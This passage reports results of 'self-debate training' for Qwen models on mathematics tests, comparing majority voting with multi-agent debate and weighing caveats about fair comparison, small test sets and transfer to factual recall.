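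Self-debate training aims to produce such critiques. The model answers a mathematics problem several times, then receives two of its own solutions in random order, usually ones that reached its two most common answers. It writes a new solution and gets a reward if the answer is correct. Training also rewards correct first attempts. The table compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, with scores averaged over four mathematics tests. Five agents vote, debate for one round, then vote again.

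| Model | Ordinary training: vote | Debate | Self-debate training: vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

For the largest model, debate went from 0.6 points behind the vote to 4.9 points ahead. The pattern across the three models suggests that a model can learn to use other agents' solutions. But a debate produces ten answers and the vote only five, so a fair comparison would use a vote over ten. When Liu and colleagues took a vote over 32 answers per problem, or four on the largest test, the same 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.0%, more than it scored with debate. Two of the four tests have only 30 problems each, so a five-point gain on either amounts to one or two problems.

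Both training methods improved reasoning, but neither was tested on fact-checking or on recalling facts about people and places. The gains may not carry over to recall, because recalling a fact gives agents no reasoning steps to recheck.
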